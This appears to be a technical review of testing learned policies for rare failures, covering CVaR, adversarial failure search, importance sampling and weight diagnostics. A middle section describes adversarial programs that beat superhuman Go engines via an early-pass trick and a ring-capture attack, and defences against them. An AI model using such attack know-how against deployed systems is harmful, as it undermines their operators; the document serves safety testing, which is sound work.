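CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of rollouts, can also hide rare failures. Suppose a failure has a loss of 100 and happens once in 10,000 rollouts, while every other rollout has a loss of 0. The worst tenth contains 1,000 rollouts, only one of which is a failure, so its average loss is 0.1, compared with 0 for a policy that never fails. If losses on ordinary rollouts vary by even a few points, this difference will be too small to notice in practice.

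Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy achieves the best possible outcome in all but a fraction of rollouts smaller than α, its CVaR is a rescaled mean (CVaR_α = mean/α when the best possible cost is 0), so ranking such policies by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by mean. CVaR at the 10% level separated policies A and B only because A always falls one point short of the best score.

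CVaR adds even less when each rollout either passes or fails. If a failure has a loss of 1 and a success has a loss of 0, CVaR at the 10% level is ten times the failure rate for failure rates up to 10%. At any higher failure rate, CVaR is 1, so policies that fail 10% and 50% of the time get the same value.

Using a smaller worst fraction can solve this problem but requires many more rollouts. At a level of one in 10,000, the CVaR in the first example is 100, which accurately reflects the disaster. A test at that level needs 10,000 rollouts to put one in the tail and 100,000 to average ten, the number Tetteh and Fleming averaged for the worst tenth. The estimate also has a large sampling error, as does any estimate based on few failures.

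### When CVaR and the failure rate disagree

CVaR and failure rate can rank two policies differently when one fails rarely but badly. Tetteh and Fleming trained one PointGoal1 policy with two hazards and another with four. The first exceeded the cost budget in 6 episodes out of 100 and the second in 38. Yet the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 116 for the first policy and 82 for the second. The first policy's six failures must have averaged between 177 and 194. Each policy comes from a single training run, and the first made no progress on the task, so these results show that the two measures can disagree, but not that more hazards make failures milder.

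CVaR and the catastrophic failure rate can also rank policies differently because they measure different quantities. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares policies for defending a simulated company network against an intruder. CVaR here is the average return in the worst tenth of episodes, and less negative values are better. An episode counts as catastrophic if its mean alert level exceeds 8, a sign that the intruder has compromised many machines. The counts below are the published rates multiplied by the number of episodes.

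| Policy | Episodes | Worst-tenth return | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 200 | −6,226 | 3 (1.5%) |
| Graph network | 100 | −6,108 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Graph network with attention | 600 | −5,864 | 21 (3.5%) |
| Graph network with attention and operating limits | 600 | −9,694 | 0 |
| No action at all | 140 | −8,984 | 0 |

The first three policies differ mainly in how they process their observations. The one with attention has the best CVaR of the three but also the highest rate of catastrophic episodes. This reversal could be due to chance, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 failure in 100 episodes is 0.025% to about 5.4%, which includes 3.5%.

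Adding operating limits, which cap disruptive actions such as taking a machine offline to restore it, had a much clearer effect. The limits made the worst-tenth return (CVaR) far worse but reduced the number of catastrophic episodes from 21 to 0. Silva found the same pattern in two longer training runs of each policy, with about 38 catastrophic episodes in 600 without the limits and none with them. A buyer who compared the policies only by CVaR would therefore choose the one with more catastrophic episodes.

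The policy that did nothing also had no catastrophic episodes, so a zero on this measure is poor evidence that a policy protects the network. The zero may mean that the alert threshold misses some of the harm. The policy without limits exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, which neither column shows.

### Matching the measure to the question

Each measure suits a different question, and each needs some supporting information to be interpretable.

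| Question | Measure | Information to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the policy fail badly? | Failure rate above a threshold | The threshold and a confidence interval |
| What cost will 99 rollouts in 100 stay within? | 99% quantile | The costs of the rollouts beyond it |
| How bad is the worst tenth on average? | CVaR at the 10% level | The number of rollouts in the tail and of training runs |
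| Has a disaster of this size ever happened? | Worst observed outcome | The total number of rollouts |
| Will the policy get through 100 jobs without failing? | Chance of succeeding in all 100 attempts | Whether the attempts repeat one task or vary |

For rare catastrophes, the most useful pair of numbers is the failure probability and the average loss per failure, reported separately. A policy that loses 100 once in 10,000 rollouts has the same mean loss and the same CVaR at the 10% level as one that loses 1 once in 100. An operator who could absorb a loss of 1 but not 100 would need both numbers to tell the two policies apart.

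## What does a deliberate search for failures prove?

A tester can measure how often or how badly a policy fails only after seeing some failures, and plain Monte Carlo may need hundreds of thousands of rollouts to produce the first one. Many testers therefore search for failures by choosing the conditions deliberately instead of drawing them at random. A successful search proves that the policy can fail, but it usually doesn't show how often the policy will fail in use.

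### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in testing systems such as aircraft and driverless cars. In each, the tester runs the system in a simulator with disturbances such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Let x be the whole sequence of disturbances in one rollout, p(x) the likelihood of that sequence in real operation, and F the set of sequences that make the system fail.

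| Task | What the tester looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x in F | One example of a failure |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | The x in F with the highest p(x) | The most plausible example |
| Failure probability estimation | The chance that an x drawn from p is in F | A rate |

Falsification ignores p(x), so it may return an extremely unlikely failure. Even the most likely failure can be a poor guide to the overall failure rate. Suppose one failing sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million. The total failure probability is then about one in 1,000, and the most likely failure accounts for only about a thousandth of it.

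The tasks can share tools. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained a network to predict failures and used it for both search and estimation.

### How a search works

The tester first describes the conditions as a list of numbers that the search can change. For two aircraft with a collision avoidance system, these might be the starting positions, the speeds and the error in each position reading.

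The next step is to define a score for how close a rollout came to failure, because a pass or fail result can't guide the search until it finds a failure by chance. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, one suitable score is the lowest value of max(h − 500, v − 100) during the flight, which is negative only if the aircraft break the rule.

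The choice of score matters. If the aircraft pass 800 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is 300. Reducing the vertical gap to 90 feet brings the aircraft closer to a collision but leaves the score at 300, so the score does not reward this change.

An optimiser then looks for conditions with a low score. In simulated annealing, one of the simplest methods, it makes a small random change to the current conditions and reruns the simulator. It keeps any change that lowers the score. If the score rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β controls how often it accepts such changes. Accepting some of them helps it escape from conditions that score lower than everything nearby but are not failures.

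Finally, the tester reruns the failing conditions with fresh random draws, because a long search can produce failures by chance. If a policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts whatever the conditions, the tester will find about ten failures in a search of 10,000 rollouts but learn nothing about what causes them. Each of those ten sets of conditions has only about a 10% chance of producing another failure in 100 reruns, while a real weak spot will usually produce many.

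### Searching for plausible failures

Adaptive stress testing is a form of most-likely-failure analysis that makes unlikely disturbances expensive. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the search chooses a disturbance x_t at each time step t, given the current state s_t. Written as a cost to minimise, a rollout's total is

−Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + λ if the rollout ends without a failure

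The sum is the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so the failing rollout with the smallest sum is the most likely one. Without the penalty λ, the search would not favor rollouts that fail.

Suppose a car takes five distance readings, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. It crashes if one reading is wrong by five standard deviations, or if all five are wrong by one standard deviation in the same direction. For a bell curve, −log p is half the squared error, measured in standard deviations, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, −log p is 25/2 = 12.5 for the single large error and 5/2 = 2.5 for the five small ones. The five small errors are therefore e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely, so adaptive stress testing should return them, while a falsification search could return either sequence.

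If λ were only 2, a rollout with no errors and no crash would have a lower penalty than either crash, and the search would choose it. λ therefore has to exceed the penalty of any failure worth finding.

The result is only as realistic as p, which testers build from data or expert judgement. If real errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, five small errors in a row are even more likely than this calculation implies.

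### Mazes and robot arms

In 2019, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues gave an early demonstration with learned policies in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes and match human performance on average. By optimising the maze layout, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, also failed in these mazes. This suggests that the failures came from something the agents shared, such as a training set that lacked mazes like these, rather than from a quirk of one network.

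*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to search for failures in robot arms that lift, stack and thread objects. The search begins with a limited set of rollouts under different conditions, such as new object colours or lighting, each labelled as a success or a failure. A network converts the camera image and a short text description into 512 numbers. Training places rollouts with the same outcome close together and those with different outcomes far apart.

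A reinforcement learning agent then moves through this 512-dimensional space and earns reward for reaching failures. It loses reward for repeating itself and for straying far from the recorded rollouts. For each point the agent proposes, the method uses the outcome of the nearest recorded rollout. The search therefore needs no further robot runs, but confirming a failure it predicts for a new condition does require running the robot.

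These predictions were fairly good. Given one success and one failure, RoboMD ranked the failure as riskier in 76% to 84% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did so in 49% to 57% of pairs after seeing five examples, compared with 50% for guessing. On conditions that RoboMD had not seen in training, its accuracy was 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. In one failure it exposed, an arm that could lift a cube in its training scene could not do so when the table was red.

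Sagar and colleagues then retrained a lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest and compared this with retraining on failures chosen without RoboMD.

| Retraining data | Size | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Failures ranked highest by RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
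| All known failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

Retraining on the found failures clearly helped, and it beat a random selection of the same size by 17 percentage points. The size of that advantage is uncertain because adding a sixth failure lowered the result from 81.3% to 64.8%, which suggests that results vary a lot between retraining runs. The test also appears to use the same 21 changes of colour, size and lighting from which the search picked its failures, so it shows that the repair worked on known problems but provides little evidence about unknown ones.

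### How common is a found failure?

When RoboMD chooses from a fixed list of conditions, Sagar and colleagues describe its output as failure probabilities. These numbers are the probabilities that the search agent picks each condition, so they add up to 1. A policy that fails 1% of the time under each of 21 conditions could therefore get the same scores, about 1/21 per condition, as one that fails 50% of the time under each. The output can rank conditions by risk, but it does not measure a failure rate.

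To estimate a failure rate from a failure that a search has found, the tester needs to know how far the conditions can change before the failure disappears, and how often conditions within that range occur in real operation. Suppose a car crashes if one distance reading is too high by more than five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about once in 3.5 million readings, or once in 3,500 journeys with 1,000 readings each. If the crash requires two such errors in a row, and errors are independent, it happens about once in 12 billion journeys, but a falsification search would report one crash in either case.

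The second crash isn't worth an engineer's time if the calculation is right, but the calculation may be wrong to treat bad readings as independent. Heavy rain could cause several in a row, and the true crash rate would then be far higher. Finding a failure is often most useful because it prompts engineers to check such assumptions.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Searches have been especially revealing in the board game Go, where programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

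The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The new adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the patched KataGo with 4,096 "visits" (steps of lookahead) per move. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With ten million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of games.

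Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering it into positions it evaluates incorrectly. Human experts have since learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had adopted, was to start a small share of training games from ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table gives results with 65,536 visits per move.

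| Defence | Games lost to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used variants of the ring attack. The defences made attacks harder and worked well against attacks that stayed the same. For instance, KataGo's December 2023 version reliably beat the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 65% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

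These results are a reason to be cautious about tests like RoboMD's, because a policy trained on a set of known failures can handle all of them and still fail in similar cases.

### When a search finds nothing

The nine-round experiment also shows that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary won relatively few games against the version of KataGo it was attacking. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence had worked. But the ninth adversary beat all of these versions, even when they used a lot of lookahead. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions were no more robust than the final one and that the adversaries attacking them had got stuck.

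The final version could also have passed a test, since a separately trained adversary never won more than 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games even when the final version had 16 times as much lookahead, which suggests the 4% figure was low mainly because that one attacker was weak.

The rule of three assumes rollouts drawn at random from the conditions of real use, so it can't be used to bound the failure rate when a deliberate search finds no failures. Most of the rollouts in a search may be small variations of one unpromising idea.

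A search that finds no failures also provides no evidence about conditions that its parameters leave out. A search over table colours and lighting cannot find a failure caused by a worn gripper. Within the chosen parameters, a tester can measure how much of the space the search explored. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Dispersion is useful for a handful of parameters but not for long sequences of disturbances. With ten time steps and two disturbances at each, testing every combination of ten values per disturbance would take 10²⁰ rollouts.

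Formal verification can prove mathematically that a policy has no failures, but it does not scale to large neural networks. A more practical check is to run the same search on a similar policy with known failures. If the search misses those, finding no failures in the new policy is little evidence that it has none.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

A low failure rate in ordinary use gives little assurance against someone who is trying to cause a failure. The failure probability averages f(x), the chance of failure under condition x, over ordinary use. An opponent can choose x, so the relevant number is the highest f(x) the opponent can find and bring about. People trying to play well probably almost never produce the adversary's ring positions, because the adversary's style of play loses to amateurs. KataGo's failure rate in ordinary games could therefore be close to zero, even though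 its failure rate against this adversary is above 95%.

For this reason, security researchers often treat a single working attack as enough to call a system insecure. That is nearly right, but it also matters how hard the attack is to find and how reliably it works. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Their search showed that finding one took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and that the attack works almost every time. A weakness that took more computing power to find than the whole system took to train would be much less worrying.

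The opponent's access to the target also matters. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can practise against an unchanging copy of the target, as anyone can with a program that is free to download. Without such practice, attacks may work much less often. The original ring adversary won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer, which it had never faced, at 512 visits per move. But at that win rate, an opponent who plays 100 independent games has a 92% chance of winning at least one.

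## How does importance sampling make rare failures countable?

Like a deliberate search, importance sampling makes failures common in testing, but it also lets the tester estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. The tester draws conditions at random from a proposal, a known distribution under which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for how much more likely the proposal makes its condition. If the proposal makes a condition 1,000 times more likely than it is in real use, a failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

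### The weighted count

Let p(x) be the probability density of condition x in real use, q(x) its density under the proposal, and μ the failure probability. Assume for now that a condition either always or never causes a failure, and let c(x) be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n conditions from q, runs the policy on each and calculates

estimate of μ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

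The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. Plain Monte Carlo is the special case in which q equals p and every weight is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals μ. The average of w(x)c(x) under the proposal is the integral of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x). The q(x) terms cancel, leaving the integral of p(x)c(x), which is the failure probability μ.

The cancellation works for any proposal q(x) that is above zero wherever p(x) is above zero and the policy can fail. This requirement is called the support condition. If q is zero for some conditions where the policy fails, the estimate converges to the probability of the remaining failures only.

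### An example with a normal distribution

Suppose a single disturbance follows a standard normal distribution and the policy fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4. The failure probability is about one in 31,600, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million rollouts for a relative error of 10%.

Now suppose the tester draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred at 4, with the same spread. Half the rollouts fail. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

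w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

A failure at x = 4 has a weight of 0.000335, and one at x = 5 has a weight of 0.000006. Failures have an average weight of about 0.0000633. Half of the rollouts fail, so the weighted count averages half of this, or 0.0000317.

The required number of rollouts depends on how much the terms w(x)c(x) vary. The mean of their squares is the integral of w(x)p(x) over x > 4, which equals e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. This is about 5.5μ². Subtracting μ² gives a variance of about 4.5μ², so the relative error with n rollouts is about √(4.5/n). Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 450 rollouts, roughly 1/7,000 as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

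Moving the centre of the proposal shows that a higher share of failures is not always better.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of rollouts that fail | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3,200,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1,100,000 |

When the centre is 8, nearly every rollout fails, but most of these failures involve disturbances that almost never occur. Disturbances between 4 and 5 account for about 99% of the true failure probability, and more than half of tests with 450 rollouts sample none in that range. In those tests, the estimate averages about 1% of the true probability. The method is still unbiased because a few tests produce estimates that are far too high, but a single test will probably give an estimate that is much too low.

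### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they happen in real use:

q*(x) = p(x)c(x)/μ

Every weight then equals μ, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. The tester can't use this proposal directly, because calculating the weights requires μ, which is the unknown. Sampling from it is just as hard. The tester could draw conditions from p and keep the failures, but this is plain Monte Carlo and would take about 31,600 rollouts per failure in the example. Practical methods approximate q* and differ mainly in where they get their information about failures.

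### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, set out this problem for learned agents. Their tester can choose the starting condition x, such as the shape of a race track or the pose of the humanoid, but not the random events that follow. The outcome from a given x can therefore vary, so the best proposal depends on the failure probability f(x). They prove that the variance is smallest when

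q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x)

The average square of a weighted term is now the integral of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this choice of q minimises it. A condition that fails 1% of the time gets a tenth as many rollouts as an equally common condition that always fails, although it contributes only a hundredth as much to the failure rate. The extra rollouts are needed because their outcomes are uncertain.

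The same formula shows when choosing starting conditions cannot help. Suppose three policies each fail on average once in 10,000 rollouts. The first always fails from one starting condition in 10,000 and never from the others, so the ideal proposal gives its exact failure rate from one rollout. The second fails 10% of the time from one condition in 1,000 and never from the others, so estimating its failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 900 rollouts under the ideal proposal. The third is equally likely to fail from every condition, so the same precision takes about a million rollouts, as many as plain Monte Carlo.

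Since f is unknown, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. The final humanoid agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used rollouts recorded during training, when the agent was weaker. The network received the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. Only the ratios between its predictions for different conditions affect the proposal, so a predictor that doubles every failure probability produces the same proposal as a correct one.

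The tester uses rejection sampling to draw from the proposal, drawing a condition x from p and accepting it with probability √f(x), where f is the network's prediction. After a rejection, the tester draws again. An accepted condition has weight A/√f(x), where A is the average of √f over many draws from p. Rejecting a condition takes little compute because it requires a prediction from the network but no rollout.

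The same predictor can also guide a search for failures. Each attempt drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. The search figures below are medians over five trained agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
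|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure | Plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure | With the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate | Plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate | With the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median gain in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor. The gains in estimating the failure rate were much smaller, about 15-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, because an estimate has to include the less obvious failures in the right proportion, while a search can succeed by returning to the same weak spot every time.

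A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions while still failing on others.

The estimates are credible because Uesato and colleagues checked them against plain counts of failures in 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. But accuracy within a factor of three is a loose standard, which plain Monte Carlo reaches after about five failures. Estimates this rough still helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Plain testing left 36 versions tied with no failures, while the weighted estimates picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain testing would have chosen on average.

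If the final policy fails in ways that its weaker versions did not, the predictor gives low risks to the conditions that cause those failures, the tester rarely accepts them, and the estimate is usually too low. Uesato and colleagues think this is less likely than it sounds, since a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. The humanoid predictor also assigns higher risks to unfamiliar poses. As a safeguard, they suggest using half the testing budget for plain Monte Carlo and relying on its result if it finds at least several failures. This at worst doubles the amount of testing needed.

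### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method needs no weaker versions of the policy, but it does need a score for how close each rollout came to failure. It moves the proposal towards the failures in steps:

1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current proposal, starting with the real distribution, and calculate their weights.
2. Sort the rollouts by score and set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous tenth pass. If this is stricter than the real failure threshold, use the real one.
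3. Refit the proposal to the rollouts that passed, counting each according to its weight.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate the failure probability from rollouts with their weights.

The refitting step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the ideal proposal and the fitted one. The weights make the fitted proposal match the failures that occur in real use instead of those that the previous proposal sampled most often.

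In the normal example, suppose the tester refits only the proposal's centre. Ignoring sampling noise, the most dangerous tenth of ordinary draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, so 1.76 becomes the new centre. The next threshold is 3.04 and the next centre is 3.32. In the third round, the threshold reaches 4 and the centre moves to 4.23, which is as efficient as a centre of 4. With 1,000 draws per round, the procedure takes a few thousand draws instead of 3.2 million.

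Uesato and colleagues did not test this method, arguing that it would work poorly when the outcome is only pass or fail. But the humanoid's lowest head height might have served as a graded score.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the method on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum falls about once in 51,000 rollouts. With 50,000 rollouts, the method's average error was 52% of the true rate, compared with 103% for plain Monte Carlo. Most of the remaining error arises because the pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and a proposal distribution with a single peak tends to cover only one side, missing half the failures.

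### Proposals that respond to the state

Choosing only the starting condition does not help when failures depend on what happens during the rollout. Controlling the later disturbances does, but a rollout with 200 steps and six disturbances per step has 1,200 random numbers, too many for a simple distribution to describe well. A state-dependent proposal breaks the problem into steps. A neural network takes the current state sₜ, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance xₜ. The weight of the rollout is a product over its steps:

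w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

where d is the real distribution of disturbances and q is the proposal. The probabilities of everything else, such as how the system responds to a disturbance, are the same in both cases and cancel. The tester therefore needs to be able to run the simulator but does not need a formula for how it works.

Importance sampling is harder with long rollouts because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 200 steps, the weight is about 190 million, so small mismatches can let a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

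Corso and colleagues trained proposals of this kind with methods adapted from reinforcement learning. On the pendulum, a single proposal did no better than the cross-entropy method, with an error of 51%. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction of fall, the error dropped to 10%. Their comparison could not show much greater accuracy, because the reference value came from 5 million plain rollouts with about 100 failures and so has a relative error of 10% itself. In early experiments, their methods failed when there were many disturbances at each step.

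*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this weakness with a method called SPAIS. It keeps a set of rollouts and repeatedly proposes replacements, favouring those that are both dangerous and plausible. It then refits the network to the updated set. SPAIS also gives some credit to near misses, so that the network has something to learn from before any failures have been found.

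They compared it with other methods on the pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground. Failure rates ranged from about 2 to 7 in 100,000. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true rate over ten tests of 50,000 rollouts each.

| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian | Aircraft collision | F-16 |
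|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Method of Corso and colleagues | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

SPAIS was the most accurate on all four. On the F-16, it learned to exaggerate the error in the roll reading just before the controller pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Corso and colleagues, since the 47% on the pendulum is close to their own result with one proposal but far from their result with two. Importance sampling also doesn't guarantee an improvement over plain Monte Carlo, since two of the three importance sampling methods did worse than it on the F-16.

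Some failures are too rare to check by plain counting. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car that must brake when the car in front stops. They fitted a model of how often a real camera-based detector misses vehicles, then learned a proposal distribution that makes misses more common as the cars get closer. Sampling from this distribution produced 52 crashes in 100 rollouts and an estimated crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while 10,000 plain rollouts produced no crashes.

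They also tried a cruder proposal, in which the detector missed the car half the time at any distance. This produced more crashes, 77 in 100, but gave an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is 33 orders of magnitude lower. Like the normal distribution centred at 8, it produced many failures but almost none of the likely ones.

The learned proposal's estimate is clearly better, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a realistic crash rate for a car on the road. The simulation draws each detection independently, given features such as distance and how much of the vehicle is hidden. It therefore leaves out lasting causes of missed detections, such as glare, which make a long run of misses far more likely.

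### Replacing the system with a surrogate

When each evaluation takes a lot of computation, a tester can fit a fast statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose what to test next. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at each untested point and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round tests three points: one where the model is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failures according to how likely they are in real use.

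One study used importance sampling to estimate how often a neural network fails to detect runways in camera images. It varied the aircraft's distance from the runway and angle of descent in a flight simulator. Of 999 evaluations, 571 were failures, compared with about six expected from plain sampling. The study estimated the failure probability at 0.0058.

Nobody knows the true value for this detector, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error after 999 evaluations was below 1%. Fitting the same model to uniformly random points gave errors of 5% to 26%. Exploring uncertain areas was essential. In a smaller test on a problem with two separate failure regions, evaluating only points near predicted boundaries gave an error of 94%, while combining all three kinds of point gave 4%.

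The final estimate for a system like the runway detector comes from the surrogate's predictions on a fine grid, weighted by how likely each point is in real use. The weights correct for the choice of points, but not for the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate labels a failing region as safe, that region adds nothing to the estimate. A fine grid is practical only for a few variables. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, which they suggest learning from flight data. According to their paper, the method was already supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

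### Testing cars among dangerous traffic

In road testing, the proposal distribution can describe how the surrounding traffic behaves. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used real driving data to train AI-controlled vehicles that put the car under test in dangerous situations more often (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). They report that the resulting safety estimates remain unbiased.

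Most driving is uneventful and teaches such vehicles little about causing crashes. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the researchers therefore removed the uneventful stretches and trained only on dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. This focus also suits importance sampling, because at any step where the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, the ratio is 1 and adds no variation to the weight.

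Feng and colleagues report a 1,000- to 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. They also tested a real car running the Autoware driving software on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add virtual traffic. The method is therefore more practical than one that works only in simulation, but the estimated crash rate still depends on the model of normal traffic. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the resulting crashes will get half the weight they should.

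Later work has extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the technique as evidence that learned methods can expose failures, and uses "risk fields" to give a driving policy more frequent safety feedback. The importance weights are needed to estimate a failure rate, but not to expose failures or learn from them.

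### The failures that the proposal never produces

All these methods assume that the failures the proposal produces carry most of the true probability of failure. For this to hold in the method of Uesato and colleagues, the weaker agents must fail in the same kinds of situation as the final agent. The cross-entropy method needs a score that guides the search towards every important kind of failure, and a surrogate-based method must have explored every region where such failures occur.

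When the assumption is wrong, repeating the test may not reveal the error. In the aircraft collision experiment, the method of Corso and colleagues gave estimates that were on average 91% too low, but their standard deviation over the ten tests was only 10% of the true rate. A tester without a reference value might reasonably have trusted ten such similar answers. Effective sample size, a common check based on the weights, can miss the same error because a failure that never appears in the sample has no weight.

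Plain Monte Carlo provides some protection, because it samples every kind of failure at its real rate. But if 50,000 plain rollouts produce no new kind of failure, we can conclude only that the missed failures probably happen less than 6 times in 100,000. That limit is about three times the collision avoidance system's entire failure rate, which was about 2 in 100,000.

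## What can the importance weights reveal, and what do they miss?

The spread of the importance weights in a test shows how much the estimate depends on chance. If a few rollouts have most of the total weight, a second test could give a very different answer. Checking the weights takes almost no computation and exposes many bad proposals, but it can't reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the sample.

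### Measures of concentration

Let vᵢ be the normalised weight of rollout i, which is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, list three common measures:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ vᵢ²

perplexity = exp(−Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ)

inverse of the largest weight = 1 / max vᵢ

The effective sample size, the perplexity and the inverse of the largest weight all equal n if n rollouts have equal weights, and 1 if a single rollout has all the weight. Suppose one of ten rollouts has a normalised weight of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each. The effective sample size is 1/(0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 3.1, so the batch is worth about three equally weighted rollouts. The perplexity is 5.3. The inverse of the largest weight, which is never larger than the other two measures, is 1.8.

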